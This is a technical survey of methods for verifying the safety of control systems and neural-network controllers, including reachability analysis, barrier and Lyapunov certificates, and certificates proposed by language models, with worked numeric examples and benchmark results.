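But *HJRNO* learns from grid solutions, and Li and Chen tested it only on systems with three and four variables. It therefore solves small problems faster but does not make large ones feasible. Li and Chen give no bound on its errors.

### Random samples in place of the grid

*HJ-Gauss* (Molu, Renganathan and Cho, 2026) estimates V at one state at a time from random samples. It replaces the Hamilton-Jacobi equation with a series of simpler equations, like those for the spread of heat, whose solutions are averages over normally distributed points. Memory use grows linearly with the number of variables instead of exponentially.

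On pursuit games with three variables, the method's relative error against a grid solution was between 0.02 and 0.13. The largest errors at single points were between 0.7 and 1.4, which is large relative to the capture distance of 1.5 units. They occurred near the boundary of the tube, where accuracy matters most. The method was also slow on small problems. It took 129 seconds to evaluate 15,625 points, while the grid solver took 1.3 seconds for 91,125.

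Molu and colleagues then ran a game with 15 vehicles and 45 variables, too large for any grid to store. They had no reference solution to compare with, so they could show only that the estimates settled, and they say this demonstrates scalability, not accuracy. They also report a safety analysis of 100,000 starlings, but they split the birds into flocks and solved a small problem for each flock.

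Unlike Park and Tu or Li and Chen, they offer a certificate. If E is a bound on the total error, the method calls a state safe if its estimated value is above E, unsafe if it is below −E, and undetermined otherwise. With a chosen probability, all the "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts are correct. The guarantee depends on several mathematical assumptions and on knowing E, which is difficult because part of the error comes from replacing the original equation. More samples don't reduce that part, so some states near the boundary will stay undetermined however long the computation runs.

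## How are systems steered by neural networks checked along the whole path?

The Hamilton-Jacobi value assumes a controller that makes the best choice at every moment. A trained neural network may make worse choices, so a robot it steers may enter the unsafe set from a state where a better controller would have stayed out. The verifier therefore has to analyse the network and the robot together over time, as a closed loop. Checking the network's output one state at a time isn't enough, because each output changes the state the network receives next.

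Most tools work forwards from the set of all possible initial states. They compute a set that encloses every state the closed loop can pass through, then compare it with the unsafe set and the goal set.

### One control period

A digital controller usually reads the state at regular intervals, say every 0.2 seconds, and keeps its output constant until the next reading. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, describe a typical computation. For each control period, the verifier does the following:

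1. It encloses all the states the system might be in now in a set with a simple shape, such as a box.
2. It computes bounds on the network's outputs that hold for every state in that set.
3. It encloses every state the system can pass through during the period, for any of those starting states and outputs, in time steps much shorter than the period.
4. It tests the result. The enclosure must miss the unsafe set throughout the period. When the goal is due, the enclosure at that moment must lie entirely inside the goal set.

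The enclosure at the end of the period is the starting set for the next one.

In step 3, the tools must solve a differential equation for a whole set of starting states at once, which they can do only approximately. Shen and Chou's method computes an approximate solution, guesses a bound on its error, and substitutes both into the equation. If the resulting error fits within the guessed bound, the bound is valid. Otherwise the method enlarges the bound and repeats the check.

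### Bounding one neuron

Even a controller with a single neuron shows why step 2 is difficult. Suppose a robot moves along a line with a control period of one second. The neuron takes the robot's position x and applies ReLU, a common function in neural networks that returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. The robot moves left at a speed equal to half the neuron's output, so it goes from x to x − 0.5 · ReLU(x) in one period. It halves its distance to 0 if it starts to the right of 0, and otherwise stays put.

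The robot starts between −1 and 2, so after one period it is between −1 and 1. Suppose positions below −1.5 are unsafe and the goal after one period is the interval [−1.2, 1.2]. The robot always meets both requirements, and the verifier has to prove it.

Plain interval arithmetic can't verify this step because it treats the position and the output as unrelated. The output is between 0 and 2, so it puts the next position between −1 − 0.5 · 2 = −2 and 2 − 0.5 · 0 = 2. This interval overlaps the unsafe positions and extends beyond the goal on both sides. Its lower end combines a start at −1 with an output of 2, which only a robot at position 2 would get.

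Linear bound propagation keeps the connection by bounding the output with straight lines in x. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the lines for a ReLU whose input lies between a negative number l and a positive number h:

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ h(x − l) / (h − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

Here l is −1 and h is 2. With α = 1, the next position satisfies

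```
x − 0.5 · ReLU(x)  ≤  x − 0.5x              =  0.5x          ≤  1
x − 0.5 · ReLU(x)  ≥  x − 0.5 · (2/3)(x+1)  =  (2x − 1)/3    ≥ −1
```

This is exactly the true range, so the goal test succeeds. The same lines show that the robot stays between −1 and 2 throughout the period, so it also avoids the unsafe positions. With α = 0, however, the upper bound would be 2 again.

For a network with many layers, the verifier works backward from the output, replacing each layer's neurons with such lines until it has bounded the output by linear functions of the state. According to Li and colleagues, one pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, a step repeated throughout a network's training.

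### Sets that keep variables together

The enclosure of the robot's states can also lose connections between variables. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes early methods that put a box around the network's possible outputs and passed it to a separate tool for the dynamics. These methods often had large over-approximation errors. If a robot's position and speed are always equal and both range from −1 to 1, its possible states form a line segment, but a box around them has to cover the whole square.

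A zonotope can represent that segment exactly. It consists of a centre and a list of vectors called generators, and it contains every point that can be made by multiplying each generator by a number from −1 to 1 and adding the results to the centre. The segment has its centre at (0, 0) and a single generator, (1, 1). The tool can apply a linear map to a zonotope exactly by mapping the centre and each generator. A ReLU is not linear over an interval that includes 0, so the tool adds a generator to cover the approximation error.

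A Taylor model can also follow curved sets. It consists of a polynomial, usually in the initial state, and an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules for calculating with such models. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and a quantity equals x with an error of up to 0.1. By the paper's multiplication rule, the quantity's square is x² with an error of up to 0.21, more than double the original error. The error interval contains no information about which initial state an error came from, so once the interval gets large, a Taylor model is hardly better than a box.

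Tools often combine Taylor models for the dynamics with linear bounds for the network. Shen and Chou note that related tools convert the Taylor model to a box before bounding the network, which discards the connections between variables. Their method avoids this by giving the network's lower and upper bounding lines the same slope, so that the network's output is itself a Taylor model. This restriction can loosen the bounds. In the one-neuron example, a shared slope of 1 gives the exact range, but a shared slope of 2/3 raises the upper end to 1.33, which is outside the goal.

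### Errors over many periods

In the one-neuron example, interval arithmetic turns [−1, 2] into [−2, 2], then [−3, 2], then [−4, 2]. After 30 periods the lower end is −31, although the real robot never goes below −1. Each period starts from an enclosure that is already too large, which loosens the network's bounds over that enclosure.

Better set representations slow this growth but don't stop it. For a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, Shen and Chou compared their enclosures with the sets of states found by dense sampling. Over the original horizon, the median enclosure had 1.9 times the volume of the sampled set. Over a horizon five times as long, it had 18.6 times the volume, excluding the 42% of runs in which the enclosure became infinitely large.

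One remedy is to bound several periods together instead of putting a new box around the states after each one, but this is slow. When Shen and Chou compared their step-by-step method with a version that bounds all the steps jointly, the joint version gave slightly smaller enclosures but took about 100 times as long.

Le and colleagues use shrink wrapping, which replaces a Taylor model that has a large error interval with a set that has none. This makes the enclosure somewhat larger, but afterwards the tool can again track how the variables depend on each other.

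Controllers that plan while they run are harder to verify. At each control period, the controller takes a short sequence of future actions and improves it by gradient descent, a series of small adjustments that reduce a cost function. The verifier has to bound the possible results of every adjustment as well as the system's motion. For a simulated quadcopter, there were 250 adjustments in five seconds of flight. The computation took 4,237 seconds, even though the starting positions covered only 0.02 millimetres in each direction. A cart balancing a pole took 19,570 seconds, or more than five hours. Verifying this kind of planner from a realistic range of starting conditions still seems far from practical.

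### Splitting the initial set

A verifier can also split the initial set into pieces and analyse each one separately. If every piece passes, the whole set passes. In the one-neuron example, splitting at 0 makes the neuron linear on each side, so the linear bounds become exact for any value of α.

With splitting, even interval arithmetic works here. Suppose the verifier uses one piece from −1 to 0 and five pieces of width 0.4 from 0 to 2. On the last piece, from 1.6 to 2, the output is also between 1.6 and 2, so the next position is between 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 and 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, which is just inside the goal. The other five pieces pass too.

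The number of pieces, like the number of points in a grid, multiplies with every variable the verifier splits. Splitting each of twelve variables into ten makes a trillion pieces. Tools therefore try to split only where it helps. Branch-and-bound, the method Li and colleagues describe, divides only the pieces whose bounds are still inconclusive. It can split a piece along its longest side or along the variable that most affects the bound. Graphics processors can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

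The benefit of splitting varied in Shen and Chou's measurements. In one test, eight pieces reduced the enclosure's volume by 70%, while the running time rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. On a robot arm with 40 state variables, 512 pieces reduced the horizontal width of the enclosure at the arm's tip only from 0.84 to 0.74, while sampling found a width of 0.48. The small reduction isn't surprising, since 512 pieces are only enough to halve the ranges of nine of the 40 variables.

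### Working backwards from the goal and the unsafe set

Since errors accumulate over the horizon, it can help to analyze the last part of it backward. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, combine forward and backward analysis in a method called FaBRIC. Their model includes disturbances, so the same state can lead to several next states. They therefore compute two kinds of backward reachable set: the states that reach the goal under every disturbance, and the states that reach the unsafe set under at least one.

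Suppose a disturbance shifts the one-neuron robot by up to 0.2 in either direction per period, the goal is now the interval [0, 1], and positions from 2 to 3 are unsafe. If the robot starts between 0.4 and 1.6, it is certain to be in the goal after one period. If it starts at 1.8, it ends up between 0.7 and 1.1, so it may miss the goal. If it starts between 3.6 and 6.4, it may end up in an unsafe position. From 4, for instance, it ends up between 1.8 and 2.2.

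Tools can't usually compute these sets exactly, so they have to err in the right direction:

- **States that must reach the goal** need an under-approximation. If the computed set wrongly included 1.8, the verifier would certify a start that can miss the goal.
- **States that may reach the unsafe set** need an over-approximation. If the computed set left out 4, the verifier would certify a start that can end in a violation.

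Errors in the other direction only make a proof fail.

To compute the over-approximation, FaBRIC starts with every state the system is supposed to operate in. It solves an optimization program to find the lowest and highest value of each variable among the states from which the system could enter the unsafe set. These values define a smaller box, over which FaBRIC computes tighter bounds on the network and the dynamics. It repeats the search with these bounds until the box stops shrinking noticeably.

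For the under-approximation, the most successful variant samples points from such a box, keeps those that provably end in the goal, and fits a new box among them. Points between the samples could still miss the goal, so it accepts the new box only if a forward computation confirms that the whole box reaches the goal.

FaBRIC then combines the forward and backward analyses. In one benchmark, a simplified car with a horizon of 50 steps, it runs 47 steps forwards and 3 backwards. If the forward enclosure at step 47 lies inside the set of states guaranteed to reach the goal, every run reaches the goal. The car is safe if the forward enclosures up to step 47 all miss the unsafe set and the last one also contains no state that may enter the unsafe set at any of the remaining 3 steps.

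The table compares FaBRIC with the forward method it builds on, using the medium-sized network for each benchmark. The forward method checks both requirements in a single run, whereas FaBRIC needs a separate run for each.

| Benchmark | State variables | Forward only | FaBRIC, goal | FaBRIC, unsafe set | FaBRIC, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 2.2 s | 10.1 s | 6.6 s | 16.7 s |
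| Simplified car | 4 | 1,158 s | 261 s | 260 s | 521 s |
| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 5,823 s | 7,350 s | 3,459 s | 10,808 s |

FaBRIC was up to 7.6 times as fast on the car in a single run. Over both runs together, it was 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast, depending on network size. It was slower overall on the other two systems, although it saved time on the rotating body when only the unsafe set mattered. Akinwande and colleagues set the number of backward steps by hand and leave an automatic choice to future work, so a user can't easily tell in advance whether the method will help.

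Their model also moves in discrete steps, so even if a proof shows that the car misses the unsafe set at every step, the car could still cross a thin obstacle between two steps.

### What current tools can verify

Developers compare their tools every year at ARCH-COMP, a competition that deliberately publishes no ranking. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, present the results for neural network controllers. Four tools took part, with 12 benchmarks:

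- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can also have curved edges.
- CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds for the network and Taylor models for the dynamics.
- JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the dynamics.
- immrax uses intervals and polytopes, which are sets with flat sides.

The controllers are small. None has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the largest systems have 12 state variables.

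The navigation benchmark resembles the closed area and the parking spot. A robot starts at rest near the point (3, 3) and must be within 0.5 of the origin on both axes after 6 seconds. A square obstacle, spanning 1 to 2 on both axes, lies on the straight line between the start and the origin. The robot must avoid it throughout, so the verifier has to check the whole tube against the obstacle and the final enclosure against the goal. The network picks a new control every 0.2 seconds, so there are 30 control periods.

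The benchmark has two controllers with the same architecture. The standard one was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained in a way meant to make it more robust. The table gives the time each tool took to verify them and, if the tool split the initial set into a fixed number of pieces, that number.

| Tool | Standard controller | Robustly trained controller |
|---|---|---|
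| CORA | 411.6 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 s, 640 pieces | 22.5 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result reported | 32.6 s, 225 pieces |

CORA could verify the standard controller only by splitting the initial set repeatedly. With the robust controller, CORA's verification time fell by a factor of about 180, and CROWN-Reach's fell by a factor of 6. The immrax result is for a slightly different system, because immrax models the network as updating its output continuously. This can change the verdict, as it did for a pendulum.

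The quadrotor benchmark has 12 state variables, and the drone must reach a given altitude and stay there. CORA verified this in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach had to split the problem into 1,024 pieces and took almost 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers shrank the range of each initial position and velocity to a hundredth of its width. There are six of these ranges, so JuliaReach's proof covers a trillionth of the original volume of starting states.

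No tool could verify the spacecraft docking benchmark, although it has only four state variables and simple dynamics. The spacecraft must obey a speed limit that gets stricter as it approaches its target. In CORA's simulations the spacecraft behaved well, but the enclosure grew uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the limit's nonlinear formula. The margin is also very small, since the fastest and closest initial state is already within 2% of the limit. JuliaReach proved the property after its developers halved the range of initial velocities, which leaves a much larger margin.

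The number of control periods also matters. In the CartPole benchmark, a network balances a pole on a cart and updates its output every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds contain 500 periods. CORA verified this system only for an initial set 40% as wide as the original in each of the four variables, or about 2.6% of the original volume.

The tools find unsafe controllers much faster. CORA first simulates random runs. If one breaks the specification, CORA encloses that single run to make sure the violation isn't a numerical error. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each showed in under 7 seconds that an airplane controller violates its specification.

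The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the verdicts hardly changed. JuliaReach got faster; its time for a double pendulum, for example, fell from 40 minutes to 14. But the remaining problems probably need tighter enclosures more than faster code.

### Training controllers that are easier to verify

The navigation results suggest that changing the controller can help more than improving the verification tool. Ordinary training evaluates a network on individual states, so it doesn't reward similar behavior across a set of nearby states. Training for the robust navigation controller represented uncertain states as sets and adjusted the network according to its outputs over each set. However, the benchmark compares only one pair of networks, and part of the difference in results may come from the routes they take around the obstacle.

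Shen and Chou include the size of the enclosures in the training objective:

total loss = task loss + λ · average of log(1 + W)

For each training run, W is the sum of the enclosure's widths over all time steps and state variables. The factor λ sets how much small enclosures count relative to the task. Training by gradient descent requires knowing how W changes with each of the network's weights, so Shen and Chou built a reachability tool that computes those gradients. Because enclosures can become enormous early in training, Shen and Chou start with a horizon of one step and lengthen it gradually.

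The method was tested on a robot that pushes a T-shaped object and on a quadrotor. Across 1,000 random initial sets, the trained networks performed slightly worse at their tasks than ordinary ones, but their enclosures were much smaller, which seems a good trade for a system that needs a proof.

They also used the enclosures in a planner that penalizes any candidate plan whose enclosure violates the constraints. In one failure, an ordinary planner moved the pusher too close to the object, hit it by accident and never recovered. Under large disturbances, planning with enclosures and specially trained models succeeded more often than ordinary planning. On a real robot arm, the planner produced about ten plans per second. But because violations are only penalized, the planner can still choose a plan that might enter the unsafe set.

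An earlier method also lengthens the horizon gradually. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, keep a list of states that violated the safety rule or came close, and continue to train on them as the horizon grows. If they can't verify one network for every initial state, they keep it for the states where the proof works and train another for the rest. On driving and drone tasks, they verified safety over horizons up to ten times as long as previous methods could verify.

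Controllers that work from camera images are much harder to verify, because the part of the network that processes the image is large. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, leave that part unchanged and measure how much its output varies when the camera moves slightly. They then propagate a set of that size through only the rest of the network. Training on such sets narrowed the range of possible actions without reducing the robot's ability to do its tasks, whereas training on individual worst-case inputs left a wider range. The set comes from a sample of camera positions, so the guarantee is probabilistic. It covers only the network's actions, so a verifier would still have to propagate those through the robot's dynamics to learn which states the robot passes through.

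## Can safety be proved without computing the reachable states?

Enclosures of the reachable states get looser with every control period, and they cover only a limited time. Verifiers can sometimes avoid them by using a certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state. If the function satisfies a few inequalities at every state, a theorem gives a guarantee about whole trajectories, usually with no time limit, and the verifier never has to solve the equations of motion. The Hamilton-Jacobi value function can serve as a certificate, but simpler functions often work too, because a certificate only has to satisfy inequalities rather than an equation.

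### Lyapunov functions

The oldest certificates are Lyapunov functions, which go back to Lyapunov's doctoral dissertation of 1892. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, describe one as an energy-like function that decreases along trajectories. For a system x′ = f(x) that is at rest at the origin, a function V proves that every trajectory converges there if it meets three conditions:

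- V is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else.
- V grows without limit as the state moves away from the origin.
- V′, the rate at which V changes along a trajectory, is negative everywhere except at the origin.

For example, let x₁′ = −x₁ and x₂′ = −x₂, and let V be the squared distance to the origin, x₁² + x₂². Then V′ = −2V, so V decays to zero and the state converges to the origin from every starting point.

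Now suppose the unsafe set is a disc of radius 0.3 around (1, 1). A robot that starts at (2, 2) drives straight towards the origin, and V keeps falling from 8 towards 0. But the robot is inside the disc from about time 0.50 to 0.93. The three conditions don't involve the disc, so proving convergence doesn't rule out passing through it.

V does prove safety for some starting points. Since V never rises, a robot can't get further from the origin than where it started. The nearest point of the disc is about 1.11 from the origin, so any robot that starts closer than that never enters the disc.

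### Barrier certificates

To keep trajectories away from a particular set, verifiers use a barrier certificate, a function B that separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, give conditions close to these:

1. B ≤ 0 at every initial state.
2. B > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. B′ ≤ λB at every state in the domain, where λ is a constant or a polynomial in the state.

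If λ is constant, condition 3 implies that B(t) ≤ B(0)e^(λt). So if B starts at or below zero, the trajectory never reaches a state where B is positive.

Suppose the robot starts within 0.2 of (2, 0), and let B = x₂ − x₁/2. On these starts B is at most −0.78, and on the unsafe disc it is at least 0.16. Along any trajectory,

```
B′ = x₂′ − x₁′/2 = −x₂ + x₁/2 = −B,   so   B(t) = B(0)e^(−t)
```

B therefore moves towards zero but stays negative forever, and the robot never enters the disc. Condition 3 holds with λ = −1.

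Ren and Zhao require a strict inequality in condition 3, which this B does not meet because B′ equals −B exactly. Subtracting 0.1 from B fixes this. The new B satisfies B′ = −B − 0.1 and is still negative on the starting states and positive on the disc.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses another version, which checks the derivative only where B = 0. With the signs used here, B′ must be strictly negative there, because allowing B′ = 0 would be unsound. For example, if a point moves right at speed 1 and B = x³, then B′ = 3x² is zero where B is zero, but the point still travels from −1, where B is negative, to 1, where B is positive.

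These guarantees hold only while the trajectory stays in the domain where the verifier checked the conditions. If the robot can leave the domain, it might enter the unsafe set later.

### Control barrier functions

If nobody has fixed the controller yet, the designer can look for a control barrier function h, which is at least zero on a chosen safe region and negative on the unsafe set. Liu and Mallada (2025), in *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions*, state the condition as

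max over u of h′ + κ(h) ≥ 0,

where u is the control and κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. Every state must offer at least one action that keeps h from falling faster than κ(h). A sufficiently smooth controller that always picks such actions never leaves the region.

Suppose a robot on a line can choose any velocity from −1 to 1, and the interval [2, 3] is unsafe. With h = 1.9 − x and κ(h) = h, the rule caps its velocity at 1.9 − x. The robot can drive right at full speed up to x = 0.9, must slow to 0.5 by x = 1.4, and must not move right at x = 1.9.

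Finding such functions takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables. Liu and Mallada therefore let trajectories leave the region as long as they return within a time τ. To keep trajectories from entering the unsafe set before they return, they require that the region contain no state from the unsafe set's backward reachable tube with horizon τ.

This requirement seems too weak to support the claim that every returning trajectory is safe. The tube contains only the states from which every control leads into the unsafe set. The robot at 1.9 is outside the tube because it could stand still, but it could also drive to 2 and be back within a second. The proof works if the tube instead includes every state from which some control leads into the unsafe set.

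### Reaching and avoiding together

If a Lyapunov function and a barrier certificate hold for the same system with the same controller, both guarantees apply to every trajectory. Suppose the goal is the disc of radius 0.5 around the origin. A robot that starts within 0.2 of (2, 0) is at most 2.2 from the origin, and this distance shrinks as e^(−t), so the robot reaches the goal by about time 1.48. B proves that the robot never enters the unsafe disc, so the robot satisfies the reach-avoid property. The goal has to include some space around the origin because the robot approaches the origin but never reaches it.

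This pair of functions proves more than reach-avoid requires, since B also keeps the robot out of the unsafe disc after it arrives. Xue and colleagues use a single function v whose conditions don't restrict what happens after arrival. For a bounded safe set that contains the goal, they require:

1. v > 0 at every initial state.
2. v′ ≥ λv at every safe state outside the goal, for some constant λ > 0.
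3. v ≤ 0 on the boundary of the safe set.

While the system is outside the goal, v grows at least exponentially. The system can't leave the safe set, because v would have to drop to zero first. It also can't stay outside the goal forever, because v has a maximum on a bounded set, so it must enter the goal.

In one example, the system follows x′ = x − x³, with safe states between 0 and 2, the goal from 0.8 to 1.2, and starts between 0.1 and 0.5. The function v = x(2 − x) meets all three conditions with λ = 0.1. Since v is at least 0.19 at the start and at most 0.96 outside the goal, the system reaches the goal by time 16.2. This bound is loose, since the actual time from 0.1 is about 2.6.

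An older reach-avoid certificate requires a function that strictly decreases over time everywhere outside the goal, including on the boundary of the safe set. No such function exists here, because the system is at rest at x = 0, so the function's value cannot decrease there. Xue and colleagues' condition 2 can hold at a rest point if v is zero or negative there.

Their λ can't be zero, because v could then stay constant on a trajectory that circles outside the goal forever. For cases where requiring exponential growth is too strict, they offer a version that adds a second function w and requires v′ ≥ 0 and w′ ≥ v outside the goal. Then v never falls below its positive starting value, so w rises at least at that rate. Since w is also bounded, the system must eventually reach the goal.

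Sometimes a few exceptional starts spoil an otherwise valid proof. Suppose x′ = x − x³ again, with safe states from −2 to 2, goals around both −1 and 1, and starts from −0.5 to 0.5. Every start reaches a goal except x = 0, which never moves. Xue (2023), in *Reach-avoid Verification using Lyapunov Densities*, gives conditions that cover almost all initial states, meaning all but a set of zero volume. They replace v with a function ρ and condition 2 with

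ρ′ + ρ · div f ≥ λρ,

where div f, the divergence, measures how fast nearby trajectories spread apart. At x = 0 the divergence is 1, so ρ can be positive there even though ρ′ is zero. In this example, ρ = 1/(1 − x²) works outside the goals with λ = 0.3, if a smooth curve joins its pieces inside them. Xue's proof also shows that the exceptional trajectories stay in the safe set. The weaker version therefore gives up some certainty about reaching the goal but none about avoiding the unsafe set.

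### Searching with sums of squares

Checking a certificate means proving inequalities at infinitely many states. Deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard even at degree four, so probably no algorithm is fast in every case. Solvers instead try to write the polynomial as a sum of squares, which is easier and would prove that the polynomial is never negative.

For the robot's barrier certificate, let q = 0.09 − (x₁ − 1)² − (x₂ − 1)², which is at least zero exactly on the unsafe disc. Then

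```
x₂ − x₁/2 = 2q + 2(x₁ − 1.125)² + 2(x₂ − 0.75)² + 0.16375
```

Anyone can confirm this by multiplying it out. On the disc, the first three terms on the right are at least zero and the last is positive, so B is positive there.

To find a certificate automatically, the solver treats the coefficients of B and of multipliers, such as the 2 in front of q, as unknowns. The search is then a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. However, condition 3 contains the product λB, and if both λ and B are unknown, the problem is NP-hard again. Many tools therefore fix one of them, and may miss valid certificates as a result.

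The degree of the polynomials is another obstacle. For one system with two state variables, Xue and colleagues needed degree 14 with λ = 0.1 and degree 20 with λ = 1. A polynomial of degree 14 has 120 coefficients in two variables but 38,760 in six.

The same technique can also search for a controller. For systems with random disturbances, *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) presents a method that finds the certificate and the controller in one convex optimisation.

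### Proposing a candidate and then checking it

A certificate is usually easier to check than to find, so researchers increasingly use neural networks or language models to generate candidates. The proof depends only on the check, so a candidate can come from any source.

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, use neural networks for the controller, the Lyapunov functions and the barrier functions. After an initial controller has learned the task, they repeat these steps:

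1. They train all the networks together, with a penalty wherever a sampled state violates a condition.
2. A network verifier looks for a violation anywhere in the domain. Many verifiers do this by propagating bounds through the network.
3. If the verifier finds one, they add that state and 20 slightly altered copies to the training data and start again.

The loop ends when the verifier proves that there are no violations left.

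In a system with many agents, such as vehicles in a platoon, one certificate for all of them would have too many inputs. Each agent can instead have its own Lyapunov function and barrier function, which depend only on that agent and its neighbours. An agent's Lyapunov function may rise for a while because of its neighbours, as long as some weighted sum of all the agents' Lyapunov functions always falls.

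Training and verification took 37 minutes for three vehicles and two hours for six, and timed out for 30. Zhou and colleagues then reused the three-vehicle networks for 30 and 300 vehicles without verifying them again. As written, their theorem about reuse doesn't cover these larger platoons, because it matches each vehicle to a different one in the verified platoon, which has only three. Reuse is still plausible, because each vehicle interacts only with its neighbours. The proof also uses a learned model of the vehicles, whose error they measured only at the points of a grid.

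Ren and Zhao trained a small language model to write polynomial barrier certificates directly. They made each of the 100,000 training examples by choosing a function B at random and then constructing a system for which B is a valid certificate. They compared the model with PENBMI, a solver that searches for the certificate and the multipliers together, and FOSSIL 2.0, which trains neural certificates. The table gives the percentage of systems for which each method found and verified a certificate.

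| State variables | Language model | PENBMI | FOSSIL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 54.8 | 95.2 |
| 3 | 61.6 | 38.8 | 73.9 |
| 4 | 50.8 | 24.8 | 41.7 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 27.2 | 24.3 |
| All 1,000 systems | 61.0 | 36.4 | 58.7 |

The test systems were built the same way as the training data, which probably favours the language model. It also means every test system has a certificate, so each failure is a failure to find one that exists.

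Cao and colleagues have a general-purpose language model propose a formula and, if necessary, a controller. A solver then tries to prove each condition or find a state that violates it. If the solver can't do either, a second agent writes a proof in Lean. In one example, the system starts within 0.6 of the origin, the unsafe set is a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2), and the model proposed the unit circle as the barrier. The solver proved three of the four conditions but timed out on the last, which contained a cosine. The second agent proved that condition in Lean on its third attempt.

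This method verified certificates for 81 of 105 systems, compared with 63 when the model had only one attempt and no feedback. It succeeded on 8 of the 14 new systems, which Cao and colleagues designed to have many variables. It also solved 8 of the 10 systems that *BarrierBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark for language models, had listed as unsolved.

Five older tools could handle 51 of the 105 systems between them. They produced certificates for 19 of these, but only 11 passed when Cao and colleagues checked the exact conditions. Cao and colleagues' own method verified 40. Some of the older tools leave out a small region around the rest point or accept conditions that hold only approximately, so users should check which conditions a tool has proved.

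### When the search finds nothing

Failing to find a function that proves safety doesn't show that a system is unsafe. B = x₂ − x₁/2 can't prove safety for a robot that starts at (2, 1.2), because B is positive there. But the robot's path misses the disc, and the function x₂ − 0.62x₁, whose zero line is slightly steeper, proves that it does.

Theorems guarantee that every stable system has a Lyapunov function, which proves convergence, but the function may not be of a kind a computer can search for. The system x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y converges from every start, and V = log(1 + x²) + y² proves it. Ahmadi and Parrilo report that this system has no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree, and *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) extends this to ratios of polynomials. No such function works because x can grow exponentially before it shrinks. From (1, 10), for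 example, x climbs to about 810 before falling toward zero.

Ahmadi and Parrilo conjectured that every stable homogeneous system, in which all terms have the same degree, has a polynomial Lyapunov function. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved this with a pair of cubic equations and checked the proof in Lean. Their system has a Lyapunov function that contains an exponential, but it has no polynomial one, so a solver that tries polynomials of ever higher degree will never find a certificate.

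A sum-of-squares search can miss a polynomial certificate even when one exists. Ahmadi and Parrilo give an example of a system that has a polynomial Lyapunov function of a certain degree, but no function of that degree meets the sum-of-squares conditions. They also prove that deciding stability is NP-hard for cubic systems, as is deciding a local form of collision avoidance. So no choice of certificate is likely to make these problems easy in general.

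### Certificates that demand incompatible actions

Combining a certificate for reaching with one for avoiding is straightforward only if the controller is fixed. If each certificate guarantees only that a suitable action exists, the two may require different actions in the same state.

Suppose a robot on a line has to reach 0 from 2, can choose any speed from −1 to 1, and must stay out of the interval [1, 1.4]. The function V = x² is a valid certificate for reaching 0, because the robot can always reduce it by moving towards 0. The function h = x − 1.5 is a valid control barrier function, because the robot can always stop or move right. But at 1.5, the robot has to move left to reduce V, and moving left would make h negative. No controller can satisfy both conditions, and the robot can't reach its goal safely.

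The same conflict can occur when a safe route exists. A robot in the plane could drive around an unsafe disc that lies between it and the goal. But at the point on the disc's edge farthest from the goal, the robot can't get closer to the goal without entering the disc. A designer who uses distance to the goal as V therefore finds a conflict there and has to choose a different V.

To avoid such conflicts, Cao and colleagues check every condition against one controller. *BarrierBench* includes 68 systems for which the language model must produce the barrier and the controller together. Zhou and colleagues train a single controller to satisfy both sets of conditions. In their platoon, this slightly increased the vehicles' average error in keeping to the desired speed, from 0.38 with the original controller to 0.43.

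## When is the end state safe, and can a brief violation be allowed?

A plan can end outside the unsafe set but leave the system unable to stay out of it. A car 2 metres from a wall and heading towards it at 100 km/h hasn't hit anything, but no action can prevent the crash. If the plan ends there, checking every state in it finds no violation.

### States from which a collision is inevitable

*Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2003) defines an inevitable collision state as one from which every trajectory the system could follow eventually leads to a collision. A backward fixpoint finds the corresponding unsafe region in a finite model. The definition accounts for how both the robot and the obstacles move, so a position can be safe at one speed but make a collision inevitable at another.

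A car with speed v and constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At 8 m/s², a realistic limit on dry asphalt, that distance is 48.2 m from 100 km/h, 12.1 m from 50 km/h and 1.9 m from 20 km/h. A car 2 m from a wall too wide to steer around can therefore still stop in time from 20 km/h, but not from 21 km/h.

*The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2006) uses the example of a car approaching a wall to describe the region of states from which a collision can't be avoided. At zero speed, the region is just the obstacle. The distance it extends towards the approaching car grows with the square of the car's speed. In more complicated surroundings, the region can look nothing like the obstacle. If an aircraft can't avoid the walls once it has flown into a winding cave, the region contains the whole cave and every state from which the aircraft can't avoid flying in.

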